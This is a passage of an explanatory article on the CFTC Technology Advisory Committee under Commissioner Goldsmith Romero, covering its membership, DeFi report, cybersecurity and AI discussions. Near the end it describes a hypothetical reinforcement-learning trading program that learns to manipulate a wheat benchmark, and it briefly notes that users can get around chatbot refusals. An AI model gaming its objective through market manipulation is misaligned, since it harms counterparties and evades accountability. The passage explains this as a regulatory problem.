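# Christy Goldsmith Romero and the CFTC Technology Advisory Committee

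## How the committee was revived and who sat on it

The Technology Advisory Committee is a panel of outside experts that advises the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives. Derivatives, mainly futures and swaps, are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat, oil or bitcoin. The CFTC oversees the exchanges where these contracts trade, the clearinghouses that stand between buyer and seller, and the brokers and dealers that handle customers' trades.

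The committee dates from 1999, according to the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee* page. It had not met since December 2020 when Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero took responsibility for it in May 2022. Under her it gained new members, three subcommittees and an agenda of artificial intelligence (AI), cybersecurity and decentralized finance (DeFi). DeFi refers to financial services that run as software on a blockchain, with control spread to varying degrees instead of held by one firm. The committee held four public meetings between March 2023 and May 2024 and adopted two reports, one on DeFi and one on AI. Goldsmith Romero had joined the CFTC in March 2022. According to her CFTC biography, she had previously spent a decade as Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the watchdog over the 2008 bank bailout.

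### What the committee and its sponsor may do

The CFTC has five advisory committees, and in May 2022 each of its five commissioners took responsibility for one. The CFTC (2022) described the committees as a channel between the agency and the exchanges, trading firms and other users of its markets when it announced the assignments. The committees have no power over the agency or those users. Under the CFTC's *Renewal Charter of the Technology Advisory Committee*, the technology committee's duties are "solely advisory" and only the Commission may decide what to do with its advice.

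A subcommittee drafts a recommendation in consultation with all its members and adopts it by simple majority. The subcommittee must then send the draft to the full committee, not directly to the Commission or its staff. The full committee deliberates and votes, also by simple majority, and must include any dissenting or minority views in what it sends to the Commission. The commissioners do not have to act on the recommendation.

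Each committee has a sponsor, normally a commissioner, whose formal job is to make sure that the committee's advice reaches the Commission. The sponsor also picks the chair, unless a majority of the commissioners object, and approves which members join which subcommittee. Only the Commission can appoint or remove members or create a subcommittee. The designated federal officer, a CFTC employee, formally calls meetings rather than the sponsor, approves every agenda and must attend every session. Anthony Biagioli holds that role for this committee.

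The sponsor's formal powers are modest, but she has more influence in practice because her office helps propose the members. *Technology Advisory Committee* (2022), the CFTC's call for nominations in the Federal Register, gave Goldsmith Romero's office a "primary, but not exclusive" role in finding members and recommending them to the Commission. The CFTC put the committee's annual cost at about $197,610, including six-tenths of one employee's time. It did not pay members or cover their travel.

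### From December 2020 to March 2023

The old committee last met on December 14, 2020, in a two-hour teleconference. The CFTC's *Minutes of the December 14, 2020 Meeting* list 15 members present under the committee's then sponsor, Commissioner Brian Quintenz. They heard a presentation on DeFi and voted for a recommendation on how the CFTC should handle sensitive cybersecurity documents during examinations. The committee did not meet again for 27 months.

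Goldsmith Romero became the committee's sponsor on May 17, 2022. The topics she named that day were digital assets, distributed ledgers, cybersecurity, automated trading, and innovation related to climate and to environmental, social and governance investing. She did not name AI, but it had its own panel by the first meeting.

The CFTC filed a new two-year charter for the committee on September 12 and published its call for nominations and discussion topics on September 22, with a deadline of October 6. In a press release on September 26, ten days before the deadline, the CFTC (2022) quoted Goldsmith Romero asking the public to help "open the aperture on membership".

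Choosing the members took until the following spring. The commissioners had not yet approved the nominees when her office published the agenda for the first meeting, according to the CFTC's *Commissioner Goldsmith Romero Announces Technology Advisory Committee Meeting Agenda* (2023). The names became public on March 13, 2023, and the new committee met nine days later at the CFTC's headquarters in Washington.

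The CFTC has described the committee's revival somewhat inconsistently. In September 2022 it said the committee had been "renewed", but it called the March 2023 session the "inaugural meeting". In May 2024 the CFTC (2024) wrote that Goldsmith Romero had, in September 2022, "reconstituted the TAC after it had been dormant".

The committee did not meet between 2020 and 2023, but it continued to exist, so in legal terms it was renewed rather than revived. Its charter runs for two years at a time. The CFTC's *Renewal of the Technology Advisory Committee* (2020) extended the charter in September 2020, as the same routine notice had done in September 2018. The CFTC's *Renewal of the Technology Advisory Committee* (2022) extended it again just as the 2020 term was running out.

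The committee lapsed when its original charter expired in 2005. The CFTC (2010) announced in May 2010 that it had re-established the committee at the request of Commissioner Scott O'Malia, who pointed to the market turmoil of May 6 that year, known as the "flash crash". The 2022 revival restarted the committee's activity rather than re-establishing it legally.

"Dormant" is a fair description of the committee during the 27 months, and "reconstituted" is fair if it refers to the members. Carole House, the new chair, used the most exact wording at the first meeting under Goldsmith Romero's sponsorship, when she thanked the chairman, the commissioners and the staff for "reconstituting the TAC membership" (CFTC, *Minutes of the March 22, 2023 Meeting*). "Inaugural" is accurate only for Goldsmith Romero's sponsorship, since her fellow commissioner Kristin Johnson reminded members that the committee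 had first met in the spring of 2000 (Johnson, *Opening Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Before the Technology Advisory Committee*, 2023).

The committee had also gone long periods without meeting before. Its February 2018 meeting was its first in 22 months, according to *Rescheduled TAC meeting worth waiting for* (Rosen, 2018). By that autumn, Quintenz was calling it the "reinvigorated" committee in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz* (2018). According to the 2022 call for nominations, the committee "has held at least one meeting per year", but it held none in 2017 or 2021. Its activity seems to have depended heavily on whether a commissioner wanted to use it.

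### The new members

The minutes of March 22, 2023, list 31 members; the charter allowed up to 40. None of them had been on the committee in 2018 or at the December 2020 meeting, although a few of their employers, including the exchange groups CME and ICE, had been represented before. In the announcement, which the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs reproduced, Goldsmith Romero said she had "reimagined" the membership.

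House was then an executive in residence at Terranet Ventures and had been the White House National Security Council's director for cybersecurity and secure digital innovation. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero at the Technology Advisory Committee*, Goldsmith Romero (2023) said House had been instrumental in writing President Biden's executive order on digital assets. The vice chair, Ari Redbord, was head of legal and government affairs at TRM Labs and had served at the Justice and Treasury Departments.

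Crypto and blockchain companies formed the largest group. They included Fireblocks, Ava Labs, the investment firm Paradigm, and Circle, which issues a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a steady value). CME, ICE Futures U.S. and Cboe Digital represented the exchanges. Amazon Web Services and IBM each had a seat, as did the security firms Kroll and Trail of Bits. The three law professors were Hilary Allen of American University, Dan Awrey of Cornell and Jeffery Zhang of Michigan. The think tanks and public-interest groups were the Brookings Institution, the Environmental Defense Fund, the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, and Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve each sent an official, and the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, sent its head of data science, Todd Smith.

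The committee had less expertise in AI than the CFTC's later publicity might suggest. In March 2023 only one of the 31 members, Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, had AI in their job title. Others had a less direct connection to the field. Nicol Turner Lee directed the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, Smith worked with market data, and Timothy Gallagher of Kroll, a former FBI official, spoke at the first meeting about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, joined later. By then Todd Conklin, the Treasury's member, had become his department's chief AI officer.

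### The three subcommittees

Each of the three panels at the first meeting ended with a motion to set up a subcommittee to take its subject further, and members adopted all three unanimously. Only the Commission can create subcommittees, and it then gave its approval. Quintenz's committee had followed the same order in 2018, with a vote in February and the Commission's approval in June. The CFTC named the subcommittees' co-chairs and members on July 14, 2023, in *Commissioner Goldsmith Romero Announces Technology Advisory Committee (TAC) Subcommittee Co-Chairs and Members* (2023). All were already on the committee, a choice that Goldsmith Romero said would help build trust among them. She wanted "deep-dive reports and recommendations" from them.

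House and Awrey co-chaired the Subcommittee on Digital Assets and Blockchain Technology, which covered DeFi, digital identity and the security of crypto markets. CoinDesk's *CFTC Names Executives From Circle, TRM, Fireblocks Among Others* reported that the subcommittee combined two from the Quintenz years and broadened their scope. It later wrote the DeFi report. The subcommittee began with 20 members, and there are 19 on the CFTC's later list.

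The committee had covered cybersecurity before, so the Commission re-established the subcommittee on that subject. Gallagher and Dan Guido, the head of Trail of Bits, led its ten members. The subcommittee dealt with the resilience of financial firms to attacks and failures, including those at cloud providers and other suppliers.

The Subcommittee on Emerging and Evolving Technologies was new. It focused mainly on AI and later drafted the AI report. Turner Lee and Smith co-chaired it. It started with 13 members and later had 14, after Wellman and Conklin joined and Michael Panfil of the Environmental Defense Fund was no longer listed. A fourth subcommittee from 2018, on automated trading, had no direct successor, although Goldsmith Romero had named automated trading as one of her topics when she became sponsor.

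The later lists add up to 43 seats, held by 29 people. House, Guido and Michael Greenwald of Amazon Web Services sat on all three subcommittees.

### Did the balance change?

In the CFTC release of September 26, 2022, Goldsmith Romero said that the financial industry's views were welcome but had "dominated too many discussions in the past", at the expense of other people's. The committee's own record bears this out. The CFTC's *Members of the Technology Advisory Committee as of February 12, 2018* (2018) names 29 people, and sorting them and the 31 members of March 2023 by employer gives these totals:

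| Group | February 2018 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, trading firms and investors | 7 | 1 |
| Exchanges, trading platforms and clearing | 8 | 3 |
| Market data, software, consulting and law firms | 6 | 2 |
| Crypto and blockchain companies | 2 | 10 |
| Technology, cybersecurity and venture firms | 2 | 5 |
| Universities | 1 | 3 |
| Think tanks and public-interest groups | 1 | 4 |
| Government and self-regulatory bodies | 2 | 3 |
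| **Total** | **29** | **31** |

Traditional finance (the first three rows) fell from 21 of 29 seats to 6 of 31, and the big banks and asset managers lost all their seats. *CFTC advisory committee touches on cybersecurity* (2023), published by the futures industry's trade body, FIA, on the day of the first meeting, noted that there were fewer traditional market participants than in earlier years. Universities, think tanks and public-interest groups went from two seats to seven.

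But crypto gained the most. The table lists Trail of Bits as a cybersecurity firm, but CoinDesk counted it as part of the crypto industry, and House's venture firm could be classified either way. Including both would give crypto 12 seats. Whether the financial industry still dominated depends on whether crypto counts as part of it. If it does, finance held at least 16 of the 31 seats, a bare majority, compared with 23 of 29 in 2018. Commercial firms of all kinds held 21 seats, or about two thirds.

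Most members sit to convey their organizations' views rather than a neutral opinion, so seats are a reasonable guide to whose interests had a voice. They are a poorer guide to influence, because the reports took shape in subcommittees with an uneven balance of members. All ten crypto representatives joined the digital assets subcommittee. On its later list of 19 members they were a majority, enough to adopt a draft if they voted together. That subcommittee also had two law professors and one member from a public-interest group, Cantrell Dumas of Better Markets. On the emerging technologies subcommittee, crypto companies had 2 of the 14 seats, and academics, think tanks and public-interest groups had 5. Goldsmith Romero came closer to fulfilling her promise of other voices on AI than on digital assets, where one industry had largely replaced another.

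The first meeting's program leaned the same way, with all six speakers on the DeFi panel coming from blockchain, security or venture firms. But the minutes also record members' skepticism about how decentralized and credible decentralized finance is, so the minority did speak up. Counting seats can't show how much this mattered, because it treats a co-chair who writes half a report the same as a member who only votes, and it doesn't capture whether anyone changed a colleague's mind.

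## The committee's work on decentralized finance and cybersecurity

Suppose Maria owns $1,500 worth of ether, a cryptocurrency, and wants to borrow against it. A bank would ask who she is and check her credit. On a DeFi lending platform, she sends the ether to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that acts automatically when preset conditions are met. The program releases $1,000 of a stablecoin from a pool that other users fund to earn interest. The lenders don't know who she is, so the collateral has to be worth more than the loan. If the ether's value falls to, say, $1,200, the program sells it to repay them.

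The service that feeds prices to the program might report a crash that never happened, causing the program to sell Maria's ether. A bank's customer could complain to the bank and then to its regulator. Maria could complain to the programmers, the price service, whoever runs the website, or the people who vote on changes to the software, but each of them could say the decision was not theirs.

"Financial regulators are used to central actors," Goldsmith Romero said in July 2023, in opening remarks that the CFTC published. The committee's DeFi report later called the lack of clear responsibility "a central concern", and Goldsmith Romero (2024) repeated the point in *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero* when the report came out.

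### The Ooki DAO case

By the July meeting, the CFTC had taken this problem to court. Biagioli, the committee's designated federal officer, had been the trial lawyer and explained the case to the committee. The defendant was a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that governs a piece of software by voting. Members usually hold digital assets called governance tokens, which give them votes, and smart contracts typically carry out their decisions. A DAO need not have directors, an office or a corporate charter.

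Ooki DAO began as an ordinary company, bZeroX, which ran a platform for leveraged bets on digital assets. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, then handed control to token holders. The founders claimed this would put the platform beyond regulation, according to HSF Kramer's *CFTC asserts DAO members are liable for actions of the DAO* (2022). The CFTC answered that DAOs "are not immune from enforcement".

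The agency pursued both the company and its successor, the DAO. Bean and Kistner settled for $250,000, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC wins suit against DAO with potential broad implications for DAO ecosystem*. The CFTC sued the DAO in federal court for the same violations: illegally offering leveraged trades to retail customers, doing business reserved for registered brokers, and having no program to identify customers.

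The CFTC's *Minutes of the July 18, 2023 Meeting* (2023) record three court rulings in the agency's lawsuit against a DAO. The court held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that acts together without a charter, and that the CFTC could therefore sue it. It allowed the agency to deliver the lawsuit through a help chat box on the DAO's website and an online discussion forum. It also held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, and so could be liable for breaking it.

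These rulings are a weaker precedent than they look, because Ooki DAO never appeared in court and lost by default. It was also fairly easy to pursue, since it had known founders, a website and members who voted. A system whose developers have given up all control would be much harder to pursue. At the same session, Justin Slaughter of Paradigm argued that DeFi should keep human governance to a minimum. The less human governance a system has, the fewer people there are to hold responsible, and committee members then asked what would happen if something went wrong.

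### The DeFi report

Awrey also spoke in July, about five ways a financial system can be decentralized. A revised version of his list became the core of the CFTC's *Decentralized Finance*, the 79-page report that he and House presented on January 8, 2024. The report does not represent the CFTC's views, despite the agency's name on the cover, as WilmerHale's *CFTC Advisory Subcommittee Releases Report on DeFi* (2024) pointed out to the law firm's clients.

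The committee's DeFi report defines DeFi as highly automated financial networks with no single point of failure, no reliance on a single source of information, and no central authority able to alter or censor that information. According to the report, many systems sold as DeFi fall short of this definition, and some engage in "decentralization theatre" to attract money and customers. The report therefore includes five dimensions for judging how decentralized a given system is.

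A hypothetical lending platform called Millpond illustrates how the dimensions work. It resembles the one Maria used and advertises itself as fully decentralized.

| Dimension | What it measures | Millpond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The barriers to taking part | Anyone with a digital wallet can lend or borrow | Decentralized |
| Development | How many people build the software, and how independent they are | The code is public, but six engineers at one firm write nearly all of it | Mostly centralized |
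| Governance | Who can still make decisions or override the software | Token holders vote, but the founders own 55% of the tokens and can pause lending | Centralized |
| Balance sheet | Who owns the assets and owes the debts | Thousands of users fund the loans, and no firm owns the pool | Decentralized |
| Operations | How widely the system spreads critical tasks among outside parties | One company supplies all the prices | Mostly centralized |

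Millpond is decentralized on two dimensions out of five. The committee's report sets no score at which a system becomes DeFi. It says only that the label fits better as more dimensions are decentralized, as the system relies more on technologies such as smart contracts, and as a small group controls fewer of the functions. The report does not treat the dimensions as equally important, and it traces many of the hardest policy problems to governance. A regulator examining Millpond's governance would find the founders, who could have paused lending before the program sold Maria's ether. If they gave up that power and sold their tokens to thousands of strangers, Millpond would be more decentralized, but Maria would have less recourse.

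Some in the industry wanted a clear threshold for how decentralized a system must be to escape regulation, but the subcommittee declined to set one. According to the transcript, the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), House told members that systems differ too much for a single test. The drafters approve of decentralizing to survive a cyberattack but not to avoid complying with the law.

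The committee's report *Decentralized Finance* is cautious about DeFi's promised benefits. Public ledgers could make finance more transparent, but investors and regulators need time and expertise to interpret the raw data. A decentralized network could be more resilient, but most DeFi systems still have centralized parts, and most applications run on one blockchain, Ethereum. Removing the gatekeepers who turn away poor customers does not fix the bad data behind those decisions, and without consumer protection it risks what the report calls "predatory inclusion".

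Automation also brings dangers. In August 2012, a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital made its algorithms trade more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The report warns that such a failure could be harder to stop in DeFi, where there may be no central firm to step in. Automatic sales of collateral can also feed a crash, since each sale pushes the price down and triggers more. But the report judges that DeFi was still far too small to threaten the wider financial system.

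According to a footnote, however, a central clearinghouse may be more resilient than a decentralized network when the risk of default lasts for days or years, as it does in many derivatives, which the CFTC regulates. Sunil Cutinho of CME, which runs a clearinghouse and so has a stake in the question, made the same argument at the meeting.

The committee's DeFi report calls a financial system in which nobody is responsible "neither feasible nor desirable". It argues that existing law already covers at least part of most DeFi systems. Regulators mostly target the applications that customers use, such as exchanges. Where that is not enough, the report suggests looking to the people who run the network, maintain its code or vote on its governance. Some DeFi advocates argue that software is speech protected by the First Amendment, but the report notes that courts have so far signaled limits to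 that defense when the software carries out transactions.

Their recommendations form a sequence. Regulators should:

1. acquire the staff, tools and data to map DeFi;
2. work out which laws already apply, who complies and where the gaps are;
3. identify the risks and rank them;
4. choose among a dozen kinds of response, from disclosure rules to plans for winding up failed firms;
5. work with other regulators, standard-setters and DeFi developers.

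The report mostly proposes further study. It lists questions for regulators to answer, including how much control over a DeFi system would justify regulating it as a single entity. The Ooki case had raised much the same question, and the report does not answer it.

The committee's report on decentralized finance (DeFi) is more specific about identity. Anti-money-laundering law relies on banks and other intermediaries to know their customers and report suspicious transactions, but a DeFi system may have no such intermediary. The report recommends that regulators decide soon what identity information should be discoverable, by whom and under what conditions. A network operator might need to collect less information than an application that deals with the public, and licensed identity services could do some of the checking.

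### The vote and Allen's dissent

Corey Then of Circle moved that the committee adopt the report. Fourteen members voted in favor, none voted against and five abstained: Nicol Turner Lee, Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading, Michael Greenwald, Steve Suppan of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, and Dan Guido.

None of the five gave a reason when voting, but four had spoken beforehand. Suppan was the most critical. He said the report ignored competition with traditional finance, whose firms would ask whether DeFi platforms had to follow the same CFTC principles as they did. He also worried about so many applications sharing one blockchain with no safety net, and he could not tell which uses of DeFi were mature. Guido called the report "great" but warned that DeFi software, like rocket software, has to work the first time, and that financial regulators have no experience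 overseeing such software. Turner Lee also praised the report and asked for more work on people with weak ties to the financial system. Saluzzi, who described himself as a novice, said after hearing Allen's statement that he wished he had heard it sooner because it was making him think.

The committee agreed less than the 14–0 vote suggests. Twelve of the 14 who voted yes were on the subcommittee that wrote the report, and seven worked for crypto or blockchain companies. Six people in the roll call are not on the report's list of subcommittee members, and four of them abstained. One was Greenwald, whom the CFTC lists elsewhere as a member of the subcommittee. Dumas, the only public-interest representative among the drafters, attended the meeting, but the transcript shows no vote from him.

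Hilary Allen, a law professor and the report's sharpest critic, was traveling and could not vote, so Awrey read her dissenting statement into the record. She thought the report gave perhaps the best account of DeFi's risks she had seen, and she approved of its refusal to define "sufficiently decentralized" because companies would have designed their systems around any definition. But she could not support the recommendations.

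Allen argued that much of what DeFi promises is impossible, often because of economic incentives. DeFi could deliver the rest only by becoming so similar to existing finance that the extra technology would be pointless. Regulators would therefore spend scarce resources on something unlikely to bring new benefits, and the report did not consider what other work they would have to give up. Investors were already moving from DeFi to AI. She objected most to waivers and "sandboxes", which let companies experiment under relaxed rules, because they would weaken protections for the public.

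House replied that DeFi would keep developing with or without the government and that the sums at risk were not trivial. Awrey had earlier told Suppan that regulators needed to look at what a DeFi system does, whatever it is called, and that the report was only a first step. The report also argues against waiting, because an established industry is harder to redirect than a young one.

The figures available at the time partly support both sides. Goldsmith Romero put the assets deposited in DeFi at $53 billion in early January 2024 in her statement, up from $38.3 billion a year before but about 70% below the November 2021 peak of $179.2 billion. The report gives a peak of over $3 trillion for DeFi projects, but the source it cites measures the whole cryptocurrency market. The smaller figures are also unaudited and can count the same money twice.

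House had the better case for studying DeFi. People were losing money in it whether or not it had a future, and the Ooki case shows that regulators need to understand these systems to enforce the law. But her reply did not address sandboxes, which are worth their risks only if DeFi has benefits. The report also calls for more funding and staff without estimating the cost, so it leaves Allen's question about what regulators would give up unanswered. The industry's lawyers found the report encouraging. DLA Piper's *CFTC Tech Advisory Committee’s DeFi report* (2024) told "DeFi builders and innovators" that the report treated the technology as promising and "in some respects, inevitable".

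### Cyber resilience

A few weeks before the new committee's first meeting in March 2023, ransomware hit ION Markets, whose software brokers use to process derivatives trades. Attackers use ransomware to lock a victim's data and demand payment to release it. Commissioner Johnson reminded the committee in January 2024 that the attack had disrupted trading and clearing for ION's customers around the world. Some brokers had to process trades by hand, and the CFTC had to postpone its weekly report on traders' positions. Because the attack hit a supplier, it could disrupt even a broker with excellent defenses of its own.

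Cloud computing creates the same kind of dependence on a larger scale, since many financial firms rent from the same few providers. Speakers from the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary security standards, briefed the committee on cloud services and resilience. In July 2023 Kevin Greenfield of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, explained how his agency expects banks to manage outside suppliers. According to the CFTC minutes, he discussed contracts that set out what the supplier must do, continuing checks that it does so, and a plan for ending the arrangement. The financial institution keeps its own responsibilities throughout.

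Other speakers that day discussed what happens when defenses fail. Timothy Gallagher defined resilience as the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks. Allen pointed out that ordinary technical glitches can also spread through a complex financial system, and wanted standards that encouraged resilience without dictating every detail. Steve Silberstein of the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where firms share warnings about threats, recommended joint exercises to prepare for serious incidents.

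In January 2024 Mitch Herckis, the White House official in charge of federal cybersecurity policy, described the government's move to "zero trust". A zero-trust system verifies every attempt to gain access, on the assumption that users and defenses will sometimes fail, whereas older systems defend a perimeter and largely trust whoever is inside it. According to the CFTC's *Minutes of the January 8, 2024 Meeting* (2024), the federal strategy includes encryption and login checks that resist phishing. The strategy applies to government agencies, not to the firms the CFTC oversees, but Goldsmith Romero suggested that the cybersecurity subcommittee consider it in its work.

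Goldsmith Romero also worked on cybersecurity more directly, through the Commission. In December 2023 the CFTC proposed what she called its first cyber resilience rule for banks and brokers, which she had led the work on over the previous year. The proposal applied to futures brokers, swap dealers and other major participants in swaps, and covered security, outside suppliers, and plans for keeping a business running and recovering after a disaster. It would have affected suppliers such as ION only indirectly, through the duties of their customers.

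All five commissioners supported the proposal, but Johnson called it "piecemeal". The proposal left out clearinghouses, which already had separate security requirements but relied on similar suppliers and faced similar attacks. She wanted parallel rules for them. The broker and dealer rule was still a proposal when the committee met in January 2024.

CFTC staff, not the committee, drafted this rule for the Commission. The committee's work on cybersecurity consisted mainly of briefings and discussion. Both reports it adopted under Goldsmith Romero came from the other two subcommittees.

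## How Goldsmith Romero framed AI in the first three meetings

AI was the last topic on the program in March 2023 but the first in July 2023 and January 2024. Goldsmith Romero discussed it in her opening statement at all three meetings. In March she described the qualities that AI in finance should have. By January she was asking who should be responsible when AI causes harm, and whether the CFTC needed new powers to hold them accountable.

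### March 2023: a definition from ChatGPT

Goldsmith Romero began by defining responsible AI for the committee as AI that makes finance more efficient, accurate and transparent while serving investors, customers, regulators and everyone else with a stake in it. She said people should be able to understand and audit the logic behind an AI-driven investment strategy, and developers should train AI on unbiased data that represent the people it will affect. She also said those who use AI should guard against fraud and market manipulation, protect personal data and avoid making existing inequalities worse.

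She then admitted that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, had written the explanation word for word. She said it seemed "pretty spot on", and the CFTC transcript records laughter.

In July she kept most of the definition, again asking for explainable AI that people can audit, representative data and as little harm as possible, but this time she didn't mention ChatGPT. The definition's main weakness is that it covers how AI should work, but not who must make sure that it does or what happens if they fail.

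The first AI speaker was Alan Mislove of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He presented the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from October 2022. Under the Blueprint, people should have:

- safe and effective systems;
- protection from discrimination by algorithms;
- control over their data;
- notice and an explanation when an automated system affects them;
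- a human to turn to when something goes wrong.

The Blueprint applies to any automated system, whatever its technology, that could significantly affect people's rights or their access to things like credit and housing. Mislove's example of an ineffective system was a hospital model for predicting sepsis, which raised so many false alarms that staff grew tired of them. He said developers should be ready to withdraw such a system. He also suggested that companies in sensitive fields, including personal finance, might have to reveal some trade secrets to allow proper oversight. The Blueprint suits consumer lending better than derivatives, where much of the trading is between firms.

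Francesca Rossi of IBM distinguished explainability from transparency, which the definition had conflated. She described explainability as a property of the technology, so a system that rejects a loan application should be able to give the reason. Transparency is the responsibility of the company that builds the system, which should tell its customers enough to use it well. Rossi added that machine learning relies on statistics and will always make some errors, so someone has to be accountable for them. She also warned that generative AI can write fluent but false text, and that not everyone checks whether it is true.

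IBM organized its work around explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy, the same five qualities that the committee later used to describe responsible AI. Rossi said that IBM's earlier, broader principles had been no use to its developers, and that the company had to add software tools, risk assessments and an ethics board with the power to stop a sale. This was IBM's own account, and Rossi did not say how often the board had used that power.

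Timothy Gallagher, then at the security firm Kroll, discussed deliberate misuse of AI, including malware, phishing and "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up an asset and then sell it at the inflated price. According to the CFTC minutes, he said AI could help these fraudsters recruit investors, create fake profiles and generate false news.

### July 2023: who decides inside the firm

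In July, Goldsmith Romero pointed out that AI had long been part of finance and everyday life, from bank chatbots to Netflix recommendations. Generative AI was new, and she said some of its risks might not yet be known. She added disinformation and job losses to her concerns, and asked whether replacing people with software would mean losing some human judgment worth keeping.

She also wanted to know how the firms the CFTC oversees made decisions about AI and who made them. The CFTC faced the same question. As a former enforcement lawyer, she could see it using AI for market surveillance and data analysis, but she valued human judgment in that work too. She did not propose any rules.

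Travis Hall of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, described the agency's request for comments on AI accountability, in which it asked how audits, assessments and certifications could show that an AI system is legal, fair and safe. The request drew 1,400 responses, according to FIA's *CFTC committee discusses technology and cyber issues*. Respondents broadly agreed that a single set of rules would not suit every use of AI, but they disagreed about mandatory audits. Auditors might need access to trade secrets, and an unreliable audit could give false assurance, a problem described as "audit-washing" in Hall's slides.

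Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings spoke about bias, which she said can enter at any stage from design to everyday use. Cosgrove (2023) reported in *TAC committee looks at AI accountability and regulatory principles, DeFi governance* that Turner Lee used the term "traumatized data" for records such as those from the criminal justice system, which skew against people of color. None of the examples of bias on her slides came from derivatives trading, but she did present the Commission with a practical choice between "soft law", such as voluntary commitments that nobody can enforce, and "hard law", which takes longer to pass. Commissioner Caroline Pham suggested starting with firms' existing risk management to handle new technology.

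Dan Guido of Trail of Bits was the most skeptical about regulation. According to the CFTC minutes, he said nobody could regulate or restrict AI to prevent bad outcomes. In slides the CFTC published, he gave two main reasons. First, users can get around chatbots' training to refuse harmful requests, and a model cannot unlearn the hacking techniques in its training data. Second, criminals can use freely available models, the best of which at the time came from the United Arab Emirates, outside the reach of US rules.

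One slide described alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend, as "a distraction" from harms that were already happening. Guido wanted better measurement of how AI could help attackers, and more investment in defense. He thought the models of mid-2023 were good at writing phishing emails but not at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in an iPhone.

Guido's argument is strong against controls on the models themselves, since criminals will use whichever model has none. It is weaker against rules for the firms the CFTC oversees, because the agency knows who they are and can inspect and fine them, whatever model they use.

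### January 2024: accountability

Goldsmith Romero (2024) took that second approach in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero*. She said regulators should first consider how to make the people and organizations that design and deploy AI accountable for it. Requirements for how firms decide to use AI could stop someone from "blindly deploying" a harmful tool.

Accountability would in turn require transparency, "rather than a black box". She wanted it when a firm designs and first deploys a model, and also afterwards, so that people could spot bad results before they did damage. Transparency after deployment matters because a model that works well in a calm market may behave differently in a turbulent one. In March she had treated transparency as one of several good qualities in AI, but now she presented it as a way to check what a firm's AI was doing and hold the firm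 to account.

Elizabeth Kelly of the White House National Economic Council then presented President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It required developers of the most powerful new models to share their safety test results with the government. In finance, Kelly was concerned about discrimination in lending and about scammers who clone a customer's voice to get into an account. She also recalled a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which had briefly moved stock prices in May 2023. The order left a lot to Congress and to independent agencies like the CFTC, which the president would not direct, so the CFTC had to decide for itself what to require.

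Goldsmith Romero asked Kelly who owns the data that AI needs and who can charge for it. Kelly answered that the country needed a privacy law and that a government pilot program would give researchers and entrepreneurs access to data. Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who spoke later, worried that whoever had the most private information would also have the best trading AI.

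In the three statements, Goldsmith Romero stressed fraud, manipulation, bias, privacy, lost human judgment and opaque models. She did not discuss the risk that many firms relying on the same model or supplier could all make the same mistake at once, or that trading programs reacting to one another could cause a crash. Kelly, who raised the related worry that algorithmic trading could make markets more volatile, said Goldsmith Romero had spoken extensively about financial stability, so she may have covered these risks elsewhere. Her nearest reference to AI escaping human control was in July, when she mentioned doubts about whether "we know what we are unleashing". She gave no example of AI causing harm in a market that the CFTC regulates; Wellman came closest to giving one.

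### Wellman's "AI loophole"

*Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* (Wellman, 2023) used the term "AI loophole" for gaps in laws that assume people make the decisions. Its main example was market manipulation, where much of the law depends on intent. In spoofing, a trader places orders that they plan to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. It is legal to place the same orders intending to trade and then cancel them because the price changed.

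Suppose a firm called Larkfield has a swap on 50,000 bushels of wheat. For each bushel, Larkfield receives the amount by which a benchmark price exceeds $6.00, or pays the difference if the benchmark is lower. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all wheat sold in the last hour of trading. Larkfield's engineers build a trading program whose only goal is to make as much money as possible on the wheat and the swap combined.

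In the last hour, other traders buy and sell 8,000 bushels at $6.00 a bushel. The program buys 2,000 more so quickly that it drives up the price and pays $6.10. After the hour ends, it sells them at $6.00.

| | Program does nothing | Program buys wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Other traders' volume at $6.00 | 8,000 bushels | 8,000 bushels |
| Program's purchases at $6.10 | None | 2,000 bushels |
| Benchmark price | $6.00 | $6.02 |
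| Profit or loss on wheat | $0 | −$200 |
| Profit or loss on the swap | $0 | +$1,000 |
| **Total** | **$0** | **+$800** |

The program loses $200 on the wheat but raises the benchmark by two cents, which is worth $1,000 on the swap. It may first do this by chance while trying different trades in training. Its learning method, reinforcement learning, makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher reward. After enough trials, the program overpays for wheat whenever the swap is about to settle. Nobody programmed it to move the benchmark, and the engineers may not know that it does.

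The company on the other side of the swap loses $1,000, just as it would if a human trader had rigged the price. The CFTC could prove the trades and the loss, but it might struggle to prove intent. The engineers only asked for profit, which is legal, and the law was not written with a program's intent in mind. A CFTC rule from 2011 also covers some reckless conduct, so a firm that ignored clear warnings could still be liable.

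Megan Shearer had led research by Wellman's group that tested the idea in a simulated market, according to the University of Michigan's *Senate testimony AI risks to the financial sector* (2023). The researchers used the same kind of benchmark, which earlier theoretical work had found the hardest to manipulate of those it studied. They wrote one manipulating program by hand and trained two others to seek profit, including any gains on contracts tied to the benchmark.

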